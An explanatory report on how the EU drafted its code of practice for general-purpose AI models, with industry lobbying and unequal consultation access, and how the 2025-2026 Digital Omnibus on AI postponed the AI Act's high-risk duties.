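The White House never published a draft of its AI Action Plan, so nobody can trace a sentence in it back to a comment. The European Union did publish drafts of its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Between November 2024 and July 2025, thirteen independent experts wrote three drafts and a final version, taking comments on each draft from a pool of about a thousand participants. The companies that develop the models also met the experts separately, and much of the dispute over the code is about those meetings.

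### What the code does

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model (whoever develops the model and puts it on the market) to keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. The Act treats the most capable models as carrying systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

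Most practical questions remained open, such as which tests a company should run and whether an outsider should check the results. EU legislators usually leave such detail to Europe's standards bodies. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, predicted that those bodies would take up to three years. But the duties applied from August 2025, so Article 56 of the Act told the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, to get a code of practice written in the meantime.

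Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. A company that signs and follows the code has a simple way to show that it complies, and one that doesn't sign must show it by other means. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" across the EU, and it could have written common rules itself if the experts had produced nothing adequate.

Article 56 also distinguishes between taking part in drafting a code and supporting the process. According to the text reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the AI Office "may invite" all providers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, industry, academia and others "may support the process". Both are permissions, so the Office did not have to involve campaigners at all. Under the next paragraph of the article, the Office must aim for codes that take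 due account of all interested parties, "including affected persons", but people affected by AI have no right to take part in the drafting.

### Two channels

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), published on 30 July, set out a procedure for implementing this article. Model providers, other companies, civil society groups, rightsholders, academics and independent experts could all apply to join a plenary. The plenary had four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, reducing those risks, and how companies govern risk internally. Participants could join as many groups as they liked, and all meetings took place online. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, whom the Office chose from independent applicants, would merge everyone's comments into successive drafts.

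Providers got all of this and, as the "main addressees" of the code, could also attend dedicated workshops with the chairs in every drafting round.

Someone writing a rule about testing a model needs to know whether a company can run the test, and the engineers who know will say more in a small meeting than in front of a thousand people. But nobody outside the meeting hears what the companies say or can correct it. The AI Office seems to have recognised this, because it promised to write minutes and give them to all plenary participants. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) repeated the promise before the first session on 23 October, but described the minutes as "high-level" and put the discussion under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard without revealing who said it.

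Sources told the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that participants never received these minutes. Most of the allegations about the process come from the groups' joint investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, published on 30 April 2025. It draws on interviews, many anonymous, and on unpublished company lobby papers. The Commission did not reply to the groups' questions before publication. The Commission's files appear to hold five sets of workshop minutes, so minutes were probably taken, but this doesn't show who received them.

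Companies had wanted a larger role than other participants. In September 2024 the technology trade association CCIA asked the AI Office to reflect the different roles of providers and other stakeholders in their "degree of participation" (*The AIA Code of Practice*, 2024). That paper can't have led to the workshops, because the Office had announced them at least a month earlier. The simpler explanation is that officials followed the wording of the Act. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaign groups that the arrangement could count as a compromise, since the Office had included civil society although the Act did not require it.

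Officials in Brussels usually hold closed meetings with other officials, but in these workshops the drafters met with companies.

### The calendar

The AI Office promised participants two weeks to comment in writing on each draft. It gave them longer on the second and third.

| | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 19 December 2024 | 11 March 2025 |
| Working groups met | 13 to 17 January | Week of 17 March |
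| Written comments due | 15 January | 30 March |
| Provider workshops | Week of 20 January | Week of 24 March |
| Summary plenary | 27 January | 28 March |

Participants had 27 days to comment on the second draft and 19 on the third, based on dates from the European Commission's page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and its announcements of the two drafts. The 27 days included Christmas and New Year, which favours a company with a policy department over a charity where one person follows the whole process.

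The order of events matters as much as the number of days. In January the working groups on company governance and on copyright met after the deadline for written comments, so their members had to comment before hearing the chairs explain the text. The providers' workshops came a week later, after everyone else's written comments had closed. In both rounds the companies talked to the chairs after everyone else had.

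Participants also found it difficult to prepare. The AI Office had expected to publish the third draft in the week of 17 February, but it came out about three weeks late. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that it reached participants without notice, and that people sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. The European Writers' Council, which represents authors' organisations, complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about a "rushed procedure". *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the Disruptive Competition Project, a policy site linked to the technology industry association CCIA, also described the work as rushed.

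Fewer people seem to have commented as the process went on. The Commission's files hold about 354 general feedback forms on the first draft, 229 on the second and 158 on the third. Some of the first drop may reflect a change of format, since later rounds had separate forms for at least one working group. But the number of forms for that group also fell, from about 150 to 107. Tiredness, short notice and disillusionment could each explain the decline, and the totals aren't enough to tell them apart.

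### Who took part

The AI Office held an open consultation from 30 July to 18 September 2024, before drafting began. It drew almost 430 submissions, which the chairs used for the first draft. The European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) lists the kinds of contributor but gives no figures for each.

In January 2025 Robert Gorwa, a researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, asked for the submissions under the EU's access to documents law. His correspondence with the Commission, *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, shows that the Commission had identified 22 submissions from model providers, about 5% of the total, and 11 from public authorities. The Commission missed its own extended deadline for a reply, and Gorwa narrowed his request to the 22 provider submissions before it began sending files. All respondents to the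 online survey had already agreed to let officials publish their answers. The Commission's general guidelines require it to publish contributions to consultations, but as Torchio and Goodger point out, no EU legislation governs how it develops a code of practice.

*Democracy and Electoral Processes*, a comment by EPD, a group that works to support democracy, says that civil society made up 11% of participants in the drafting and industry nearly half. These figures are usually the ones quoted, but the comment gives no source for them. The Commission's announcements put the total at nearly 1,000 participants at the start and over 1,400 by the end, but give no percentages. The 11% is plausible, but nobody can check it without a source or a definition of "civil society".

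According to the campaign groups, the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, and 15 American companies made up almost half of the reported list for the provider workshops. That puts the list at a little over 30, or about 8% of the approved organisations.

If EPD's figure is right, most industry participants were not model providers. They included trade associations and companies that build products on other firms' models. Their interests sometimes conflict with the providers'. For example, a company that builds a recruitment tool on another firm's model wants detailed documentation about that model, and the developer would often prefer to provide less. Civil society groups objected that the third draft left the assessment of some risks to these downstream companies. The "industry" share of nearly half therefore overstates how many participants agreed with Google or Meta.

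Google said in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that "model developers [were] heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Providers were outnumbered, at perhaps one organisation in twelve, but they had more access than the others because they could attend every meeting open to other stakeholders and also had their own.

The labels for participants were inconsistent in this case too. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the code overly prescriptive and described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". The chairs were academics and other independent experts, so whether civil society led the process depends on whether they count as part of it.

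### Inside the meetings

The working group meetings were closer to webinars than negotiations. Participants sent questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool, and others could vote for them. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute or type comments, and could react only with emojis. The Commission's account of the first round, reposted as *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, is more favourable but consistent with this description. It says the chairs would invite "a balanced set of stakeholders" to speak, and everyone else could use interactive tools.

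The effect of up-voting depends on who is present and whether they know each other. Suppose a meeting has 450 people from industry and 110 from civil society, and each side votes for its own questions. If people can up-vote as many questions as they like, a united industry side takes all of the top ten places. If industry participants instead cast one vote each, spread evenly across ten questions, each of those questions gets 45 votes, and a single question that all 110 civil society participants support comes first. A small group can therefore do well if its members coordinate.

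Participants found it hard to coordinate because they had no full list of who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a list and did not get it, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. Companies had an easier time because there were few of them, most knew each other, and trade associations already existed to coordinate them.

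On 17 January 2025 the AI Office presented its plan for the template that providers must use to summarise their training data, a document it was preparing alongside the code. Stakeholders then had two weeks to respond by email in no more than 500 words. In the slides from that session, the European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), officials condensed the views from the earlier consultation into two columns headed "Balance needed". Providers opposed disclosing individual works or web addresses and wanted a broad reading of trade secrets. Rightsholders and non-governmental organisations wanted every source disclosed, work by work.

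The Office's proposal lay between the positions in the two columns. Providers would list the top 10% of the internet domains they had scraped for each type of data, with a lighter rule for small companies. They would "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe", as the Office put it. The two-column layout gave 22 providers as much space as all the rightsholders and campaigners together. This is reasonable in a summary of arguments, since repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger, but it also makes the midpoint look like the natural answer. A list of domains would tell a novelist little about whether a company had copied her book.

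The slides gave stakeholders an address at Intellera, an Italian consultancy, for their 500 words. The campaign groups' sources had said that the outside contractors reviewed or summarised written input, and the address confirms that some of it went to them. The AI Office had hired Intellera, the French consultancy Wavestone and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank. The groups found that Wavestone had been a Microsoft partner, that Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with most of the large providers, and that several of those providers were paying members of the think tank. Euronews (2025) reported that the groups complained about this to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, thought the ties were "not illegal" and did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, but he considered them politically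 problematic. Nobody has produced an example of a comment that the contractors distorted.

Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop like those held for AI providers. In March 2025, after the third draft, the chairs said they planned additional workshops for civil society and for downstream companies. By then the providers were about to have their fourth workshop. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression organisation, said civil society got a single workshop, where officials told participants "there would only be minor changes possible".

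### Three provisions from draft to draft

The three provisions below drew some of the heaviest lobbying, and they ended up in quite different places.

| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of risks that providers must assess | Among "other types of risk for potential consideration" | Optional list gone, but discrimination not named |
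| Training data from third parties | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | Main duties limited to material crawled from the web |
| Outside evaluation of the riskiest models | Included | Included | Kept, with an exemption for models "similarly safe" to ones that already comply |

**Discrimination.** The first draft had a single list of six systemic risks. The second split the list into risks that every provider of a top model must assess, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and "additional risks for consideration", which companies could leave aside. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination, such as a widely used model systematically ranking job applicants by ethnicity, to the optional list. Torchio and Goodger date that move to the second draft, but the campaign groups' dating of it to the third fits better, because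 Google and Microsoft were still asking for the change after reading the second.

Under the third draft, providers would have to assess discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of their models. Van der Geest objected that the providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

The final version removed the optional list. Signatories must now consider a wider range of possible risks, including major accidents and harm to mental health or fundamental rights, and decide whether each is systemic. The final chapter also names four risks that signatories must always treat as systemic: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination isn't one of them, and Torchio and Goodger recommend adding it. Critics got the optional label removed, but companies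 kept most of its practical effect, because whether they assess discrimination still depends largely on their own analysis.

The second draft required providers to carry out copyright due diligence on datasets they obtained from others. The third draft required only reasonable efforts to get adequate information about those datasets. It also replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described the section as the core measures of the second draft "in a simplified and clearer form". The section was simpler, but the announcement did not mention that the duties themselves had changed.

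The final copyright chapter has five measures, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). One commits signatories to respect copyright owners' machine-readable opt-outs when crawling the web. Torchio and Goodger criticise the chapter for covering little beyond web crawling, since companies also get training data from users of their platforms and from connected devices. The companies had some legal support for this narrow scope, because the Act requires a provider to have a policy for complying with copyright law but doesn't say that the provider must investigate its suppliers.

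Providers also pushed back on outside evaluation, though much less than on copyright, according to a person at a non-profit who followed the talks. The requirement stayed in the code. Before releasing a new model with systemic risk, a signatory must let independent evaluators examine it and give them free access to the most capable version. Models that are similarly safe to an earlier one are exempt, which could become a loophole. Torchio and Goodger think companies may use the exemption less because they want to present each release as a leap forward, but a company could easily advertise a model as much more capable while telling regulators it is no more dangerous than the last one.

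They also report that in the final months the code lost its protections for whistleblowers and its adequacy assessments for providers. Regulators receive full reports on a model's risks only when the company releases it, which leaves them little time to react to a dangerous model and does not cover models used only internally. A member of the European Parliament later complained that an energy provision in the code did not match what the Act requires, and in October 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the inquiry by urging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

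### What the lobby papers can prove

The campaign groups' best evidence is a pair of confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft used identical words to argue for moving large-scale illegal discrimination to the optional list. The next draft made that change. Both companies also objected that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof", and the next draft softened them.

The identical wording is good evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated or worked from a text someone else supplied, but it is not evidence of why the chairs changed the draft. The relevant evidence for that is the match between the companies' requests and the chairs' changes, which could have several explanations.

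The chairs may have had a legal reason of their own for leaving discrimination off the mandatory list. The AI Office's 2024 summary of the Act describes systemic risks as those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, a phrase from the Act that critics saw as a loophole. Much smaller models can discriminate too, so a careful lawyer could conclude that discrimination doesn't belong on the list. But the summary also mentions reasonably foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, which supports the opposite reading. The Act therefore left the chairs a choice, and the companies were lobbying over it.

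Other participants, such as academics, may also have asked for a shorter mandatory list, in which case the companies' papers could match the outcome without having caused it. The chairs had hundreds of comments on the second draft, and the Commission has not published them as a set.

The campaign groups also selected their examples. If companies and civil society groups each made forty requests and the chairs granted ten from each side, a report describing only the companies' ten successes would suggest that companies had captured the process. Counting every request from every side, including the failures, and comparing success rates would correct for this. Outside evaluation would count at least partly as a failure for the companies. Researchers could do most of this work with the feedback forms in the Commission's files, but the success rates could still mislead because a company may ask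 for what it already expects to get.

The papers that Google and Microsoft sent to national governments suggest a further route of influence. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, also sent Sweden's ministry a paper calling copyright the "make or break" chapter. Governments sit on the AI Board, which met the chairs during the drafting and helped decide whether the finished code was adequate. A company could therefore reach the drafters through its own workshops and through a sympathetic ministry, but only the workshops were part of the published procedure.

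The American mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, but it came too late to explain the third draft. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported the letter in Euronews on 30 April 2025, seven weeks after that draft came out. The letter may have influenced the final text. Vice President JD Vance had warned in Paris in February that European regulation could kill the technology, and the chairs presumably knew of his warning.

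The companies' lobbying probably affected the discrimination and copyright provisions. They had the means, they asked for specific changes, and the changes followed within weeks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, also concludes that industry participation shaped the code "to a significant extent". But the evidence doesn't show how much of the shift came from the workshops, which is the part a different consultation design would have changed.

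### Bargaining over signatures

The code was voluntary and would be close to useless if no major company signed it, as those involved knew. Meta's top lobbyist said in February 2025, before the third draft existed, that the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on its participation. An unnamed civil society representative told the campaign groups that the chairs didn't want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

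This weakens the case that the companies' power came from the workshops. If the AI Office had put Google in the same muted webinar as the European Writers' Council, Google could still have refused to sign, and the Council would have had nothing comparable to withhold. Civil society groups could only threaten to leave, and Reporters Without Borders did leave. Others stayed because they feared the text would be worse without them, although staying allowed the Commission to describe the process as inclusive. The Canadian groups that boycotted their government's survey had faced a similar choice.

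Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that the Commission had more power than it used. Paul Nemitz is a former director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance organisation. They wrote that the Commission could give the code general validity even if no company signed it, and companies that ignored it would then have to show that their own methods were just as good. In their view, officials had made signatures "the currency of the Code's success", which let companies use refusal to sign as a threat. The argument is persuasive on the law but weaker on the politics, since Virkkunen had promised in February that the code would not create any extra burden, and imposing it on unwilling American companies would have been hard to reconcile with that promise.

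The last months of drafting were the least open. Participants sent their final comments on the third draft by 30 March. The chairs then finished the text in private and missed the Act's deadline of 2 May. Nemitz and Oueslati alleged, without citing a document, that leading American companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission in this period and exclusive access to the latest version. However, Torchio and Goodger report that experts from the working groups described a distinct lack of transparency from about the time of the third draft, in contrast to the openness of the first months. If the allegation is true, this access mattered more than the workshops, because outsiders could not comment on a text they had not seen.

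The main safeguard was the independent experts who wrote the drafts. The AI Office had chosen them partly for their independence, and they published three versions that anyone could criticise. The final code still has a chapter on safety and security, with outside evaluation, incident reporting and public summaries, despite opposition from several of the companies it covers. Torchio and Goodger judged that the Commission had "for the most part" managed the process skilfully, but that the late secrecy and concessions had put the code's aims at risk. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow.

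Unequal access is the best-supported allegation, because the Commission described it in its own documents. It is harder to show that this access led to a weak code, because the final text was stronger than the third draft in at least one place, and companies that could refuse to sign would have had influence under any consultation format.

### Who signed

The experts delivered the final code on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties took effect. The IAPP reported that technology businesses were pressing for a delay to the Act and that the Commission refused. The EU later postponed other parts of the Act. The Commission also said that, in the first year, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. The Commission would enforce the rules with fines from August 2026.

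The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

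Of the eleven companies that the campaign groups named as invited to the workshops, six signed the code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Apple, Hugging Face, Meta, Silo AI and SoftBank did not. Some of these five may have had no model that needed the code. But Meta, which had the same access as the rest, objected to the second draft as "regulatory overreach" and did not sign even after the text had moved closer to its position. Google had also complained, but it signed.

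Signing the code brought continued access to the AI Office, which chairs a taskforce that the signatories set up to help apply the code consistently. The Office must review the code at least every two years, so the taskforce may settle questions of interpretation long before the wider group of participants can comment on another draft.

### The next code, on labelling AI content

The AI Office soon began a second code under the same Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content such as deepfakes. The European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice* (2025), published on 4 September, again asked organisations to express interest by category, but the categories were wider. They included companies that make generative systems, providers of transparency techniques such as watermarking, associations of businesses that use these systems, civil society organisations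 and academic experts.

This changed who was invited more than how the process worked. The Office still decided which applicants were eligible, as it had in 2024. Torchio and Goodger hoped the procedure would improve for the new code, and asked the Commission to write official rules for drafting codes that would provide fairer representation and more transparency. They published that advice nineteen days after the invitation, so the AI Office had begun its second code before anyone had formally reviewed how it ran the first.

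## The European Union's AI simplification law, 2025 to 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on time in August 2025. Its most detailed duties, for "high-risk" AI systems, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed this law on 19 November 2025 as part of a package to simplify EU digital rules. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have started, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

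A high-risk system is one that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It may be software for a sensitive use, such as hiring or policing, or part of a product, such as a car or a toy. Its provider must check the training data, keep records, make sure people can oversee it, and carry out a formal assessment before selling it. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, 16 months later than first planned, and on 2 August 2028 for products, 12 months later than first planned.

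The Commission had proposed more flexible start dates. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for national governments, explains that the rules would start 6 months (for sensitive uses) or 12 months (for products) after the Commission confirmed that companies had enough standards and guidance to comply. The latest possible start dates were December 2027 and August 2028, which are the dates in the final law.

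Besides changing dates, the proposal would no longer require companies to make sure their staff understood AI. Providers that judged their own system too minor to count as high-risk would no longer have to enter it in an EU database. The AI Office would supervise more systems itself.

### Whom the Commission asked

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis accompanying the proposal, describes five ways officials gathered views on the AI Act.

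| Channel | Dates in 2025 | Who could take part | Who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire on the EU's AI strategy, with a part on the Act | 9 April to 4 June | Anyone | 230 respondents, 57% of them business |
| Panel of small and medium-sized firms | 4 September to 16 October | Firms in an EU business support network | 106 |
| Call for evidence on the whole digital package | 16 September to 14 October | Anyone | 512 respondents, 63% of them business |
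| Survey of AI Pact members | 16 to 30 September | Companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early | 44 |
| "Reality check" on the Act | 16 September | Applicants whom officials selected, plus invited guests | About 10 from business, 2 from civil society |

The call for evidence was the only open consultation on the package as a whole. Of the 512 responses, about 184 came from business associations and 139 from companies, two thirds of which were small or medium-sized. Non-governmental organisations sent about 48, trade unions 11 and consumer organisations 8, together 13% of the total. Private citizens sent about 50. Business supplied about 63% of the responses, compared with 42% a few months later, when the Commission consulted on its own lawmaking rules.

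The call's breadth may have favoured large organisations. Respondents could comment on data protection, cookie banners, cybersecurity, digital identity and AI in the same four weeks. A trade association can give each subject to a different specialist, while a charity with one digital policy officer has to choose which to cover. Data protection and cookies drew the most comments. The Commission calls the feedback on AI "substantial" but doesn't say how many of the 512 respondents wrote about it.

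The "reality check" was a targeted consultation. Officials advertised it through two EU networks that support businesses and through the AI Pact, then chose participants from those who applied. They also invited two civil society organisations. The group met online for two and a half hours under the Chatham House rule. Companies could apply without an invitation, but a patients' group or a trade union was unlikely to see the advertisement.

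The mix of people in such a meeting can affect the evidence it produces. In a session on cookies the day before, a business association said that a cookie banner cost a medium-sized publisher between €100,000 and €500,000 a year. Civil society participants disputed the figure, and officials recorded both views. In the AI session, a business association put the cost of complying at €100,000 for each high-risk project. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated about €10,000, plus up to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The official account of the AI session does not record anyone questioning the €100,000 figure.

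The Commission followed some of its standard consultation rules but not others. The call for evidence ran for the normal four weeks, and officials published a long summary of what each channel produced. But the questionnaire on the AI strategy ran for eight weeks instead of the usual twelve, and the Commission held no questionnaire consultation on the proposal itself. Officials also fell short of the rule that they should seek a whole spectrum of views, because three of the five channels were entirely or almost entirely for businesses and none was for the people whom high-risk systems assess, such as job applicants.

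### Simplification as the starting point

The Commission published the call under the heading "Simplification". MLex's *Call for feedback opens on streamlining EU rules on data, cybersecurity, AI* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the goal was to make business in Europe easier while keeping high standards for online fairness and safety.

Digital rights groups rejected that description but still responded. EDRi, a European network of such groups, headed one section of its *Consultation response to the European Commission’s call for evidence* (2025) "Calling 'deregulation' for what it is". The Austrian group epicenter.works argued in its *Response to the Commission’s call for evidence for the Digital Omnibus* (2025) that officials were blaming regulation for failures in funding, procurement and digital skills. The framing did not keep objections out, because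 respondents could write what they liked and more than three quarters attached a document.

The consultation's design seems to have had more effect on how officials used the answers. The European Commission names the high-risk timetable as stakeholders' main concern, citing 77.5% of companies developing AI as calling this their main challenge. But those companies had chosen an option about the lack of standards, guidance and other tools, and a company that chose it may have wanted a delay or may have wanted the guidance sooner. The figure represents 62 companies, which implies that about 80 answered the question.

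Many small firms wanted guidance on the Act. In the call for evidence, they asked for support tools, subsidised assessments and simpler compliance more than for changes to the law. In the panel of small firms, the most common difficulty with the Act was working out whether it applied to them (30%), ahead of getting access to standards and guidance (18%). They most wanted templates and toolkits, followed by a contact point for free advice.

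Even so, a broad majority of the businesses that answered the call, especially the large ones, said they wanted a later timetable. *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for at least 24 months, arguing that key standards were unlikely before December 2026. Almost all the non-governmental organisations that responded opposed a delay, as did some citizens and standards bodies. They argued that it would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

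### Why there was no impact assessment

Before it proposes a significant law, the Commission normally writes an impact assessment comparing several options, including doing nothing. It wrote none for the Digital Omnibus on AI. In the proposal, the Commission wrote that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options it could usefully test and compare. The Estonian government circulated a copy of the proposal to its ministries with Riigikantselei's *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025).

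The second reason is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own summary of the call for evidence. Businesses had suggested a grace period of about a year without penalties, a full postponement of 6 to 24 months, and different starting dates for different sectors. Non-governmental organisations wanted no delay. These four options would leave people without enforceable protection for different lengths of time.

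The staff working document partly fills the gap, but mainly on the side of savings. The Commission estimated that the delay would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million a year. To get there, it asked AI Pact members how much more compliance would cost without standards:

- 20% expected an increase of more than 80%;
- 13% expected between 50% and 80%;
- 27% expected between 20% and 50%;
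- the rest gave no figure.

Officials put the average increase at 34%, using a cautious method that assigned 80%, 65% and 35% to the three groups and zero to everyone else. They then applied the 34% to yearly costs of €200 million to €600 million, taken from the 2021 estimates. However, the evidence is thin. The exact percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so they probably come from 15 or 30 companies.

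The Commission did not quantify the proposal's drawbacks. Its staff working document acknowledges that a delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but concludes in a short paragraph that this "appears proportionate" because rules that companies could not follow would restrict their freedom to do business. The proposal itself says it is "not expected to modify the impact" on fundamental rights. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a critique by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, argues that the Commission should at least have considered what the delay would mean for individuals. The Centre also warns that opponents could challenge the law in court because this evidence is missing.

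The Commission bypassed the usual impact assessment, but it did consult, if briefly and unevenly, so some of the criticism was unfair. On the day of the proposal, Euronews quoted Francine Cunningham, who handles regulatory affairs at the law firm Bird & Bird, as saying that the omnibus process "bypasses the usual impact assessments and consultations".

### The Ombudsman's three cases

Six days after the Commission proposed the AI law, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared other urgent proposals. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions but cannot force them to change. The three cases concerned companies' duties to check their supply chains for harm to people and the environment, the EU's farm policy, and migrant smuggling. Her finding did not cover the AI law, though critics of the digital package, including the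 Delors Centre, have cited the finding.

The first of these had also begun as a simplification omnibus. Eight civil society organisations complained that the Commission had held no public consultation on it. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning how the Commission prepared a legislative proposal* (2025) records that she asked which companies officials had invited to meetings that February and how they had chosen them. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, argued in its *Comments on the Commission's Reply to Ombudsman's complaint on Omnibus I Maladministration* that the Commission had not justified omitting the consultation and the impact assessment.

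In all three cases the Commission had pleaded urgency. Its rules let it skip steps for urgent proposals but do not define urgency. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), which closed the cases on 23 June, shows that officials justified it differently each time. They cited the changing priorities of the Commission's leaders for the sustainability proposal, geopolitical trends for migrant smuggling, and farmers' protests for farm policy. Anjinho reasoned that if urgency is read this way, any situation is urgent if the leadership decides it is, and the public cannot predict when the rules will apply.

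She also found that the Commission had kept poor records of who authorised the exceptions and had published its supporting analysis late. On the sustainability and farm proposals, it had not sought broad and balanced views. Its own departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal. Anjinho accepted that the Commission needs room to react quickly. She asked it to define urgency, record and explain each exception, and set minimum standards for urgent consultations.

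The Commission agreed to record and explain exceptions in future. In April 2026 it listed four factors it would consider when judging urgency: shocks or crises, the consequences of not acting, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". Anjinho found the last too vague and feared that urgent lawmaking could become the norm. She closed the cases because the Commission had broadly accepted her recommendations, but said she would watch how it applied its revised rules.

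### How her reasoning applies to the AI law

The AI law would probably pass a test of urgency. Its deadline was set in legislation, which is one of the Commission's four considerations and the easiest for an outsider to check. But the Commission justified the missing impact assessment on the grounds that the amendments were technical, not that they were urgent, so a better definition of urgency would not have changed its decision.

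In its April plan, the Commission also distinguishes major laws from "targeted initiatives", which make existing laws work better without significantly altering their aims, and it may apply its rules differently to the two. The Commission's description of the AI law closely fits the second category. Anjinho took no position on the distinction because the details were unclear.

Her criticism of calls for evidence applies to the AI law most directly. A call comes early, when officials have said little about their plans, and she thinks people should also be able to comment once the Commission has chosen its preferred option. The call on the digital package closed 36 days before the Commission published the proposal. Respondents could argue for or against a delay, but they could not comment on the proposed trigger or the two final dates.

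She also questioned whether reality checks allow balanced representation, and the figures for the AI session partly support her doubt. In other respects, the Commission did better on the AI law than in her three cases. It held an open call on the whole package and published its analysis with the proposal, although its rules for urgent proposals allow three more months to publish it.

### The case for speed

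In May 2023, the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical standards, but they missed their deadline of 31 August 2025. A company may comply without the standards, but one that follows them is presumed to meet the law, and in some cases can assess its own system instead of paying an outside body to do it. Many governments also missed their deadline of 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Companies that needed an outside assessment depended on those authorities to approve the assessors.

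A longer consultation in the autumn would have risked delaying the law until after the high-risk duties began to apply. A 12-week consultation opened on 16 September, the day the call began, would have closed on 9 December, eight weeks after the call did. If every later step had also slipped by eight weeks, the law would have come into force around 21 September 2026. The high-risk duties would by then have applied for seven weeks, with no standards and, in many countries, nobody ready to enforce them.

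The Commission could have started consulting earlier. By 4 June 2025, when the questionnaire on the AI strategy closed, companies had already told it that the lack of standards and guidance was their main obstacle. A 12-week consultation opening the next day would have ended in August. The Commission could have asked about a delay without proposing one, since officials might reasonably have worried that a proposal made before the standards were due would take pressure off the people writing them.

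They could also have split the law in two, because only the dates were urgent. The duty to train staff had applied since February 2025, so no deadline was approaching, and the registration duty could have been postponed along with the high-risk rules. A short law on the dates alone would probably have passed faster, leaving time for a normal consultation on the rest.

### Whether a fuller consultation would have changed the delay

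The design of the consultation probably made little difference to the outcome, since public authorities had raised the same worries about the timetable as businesses had. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), national governments agreed their negotiating position on 13 March 2026, less than four months after the proposal. Parliament adopted its own on 26 March, and negotiations between the two began that day. Governments that had not yet named their enforcement authorities had a reason to want more time.

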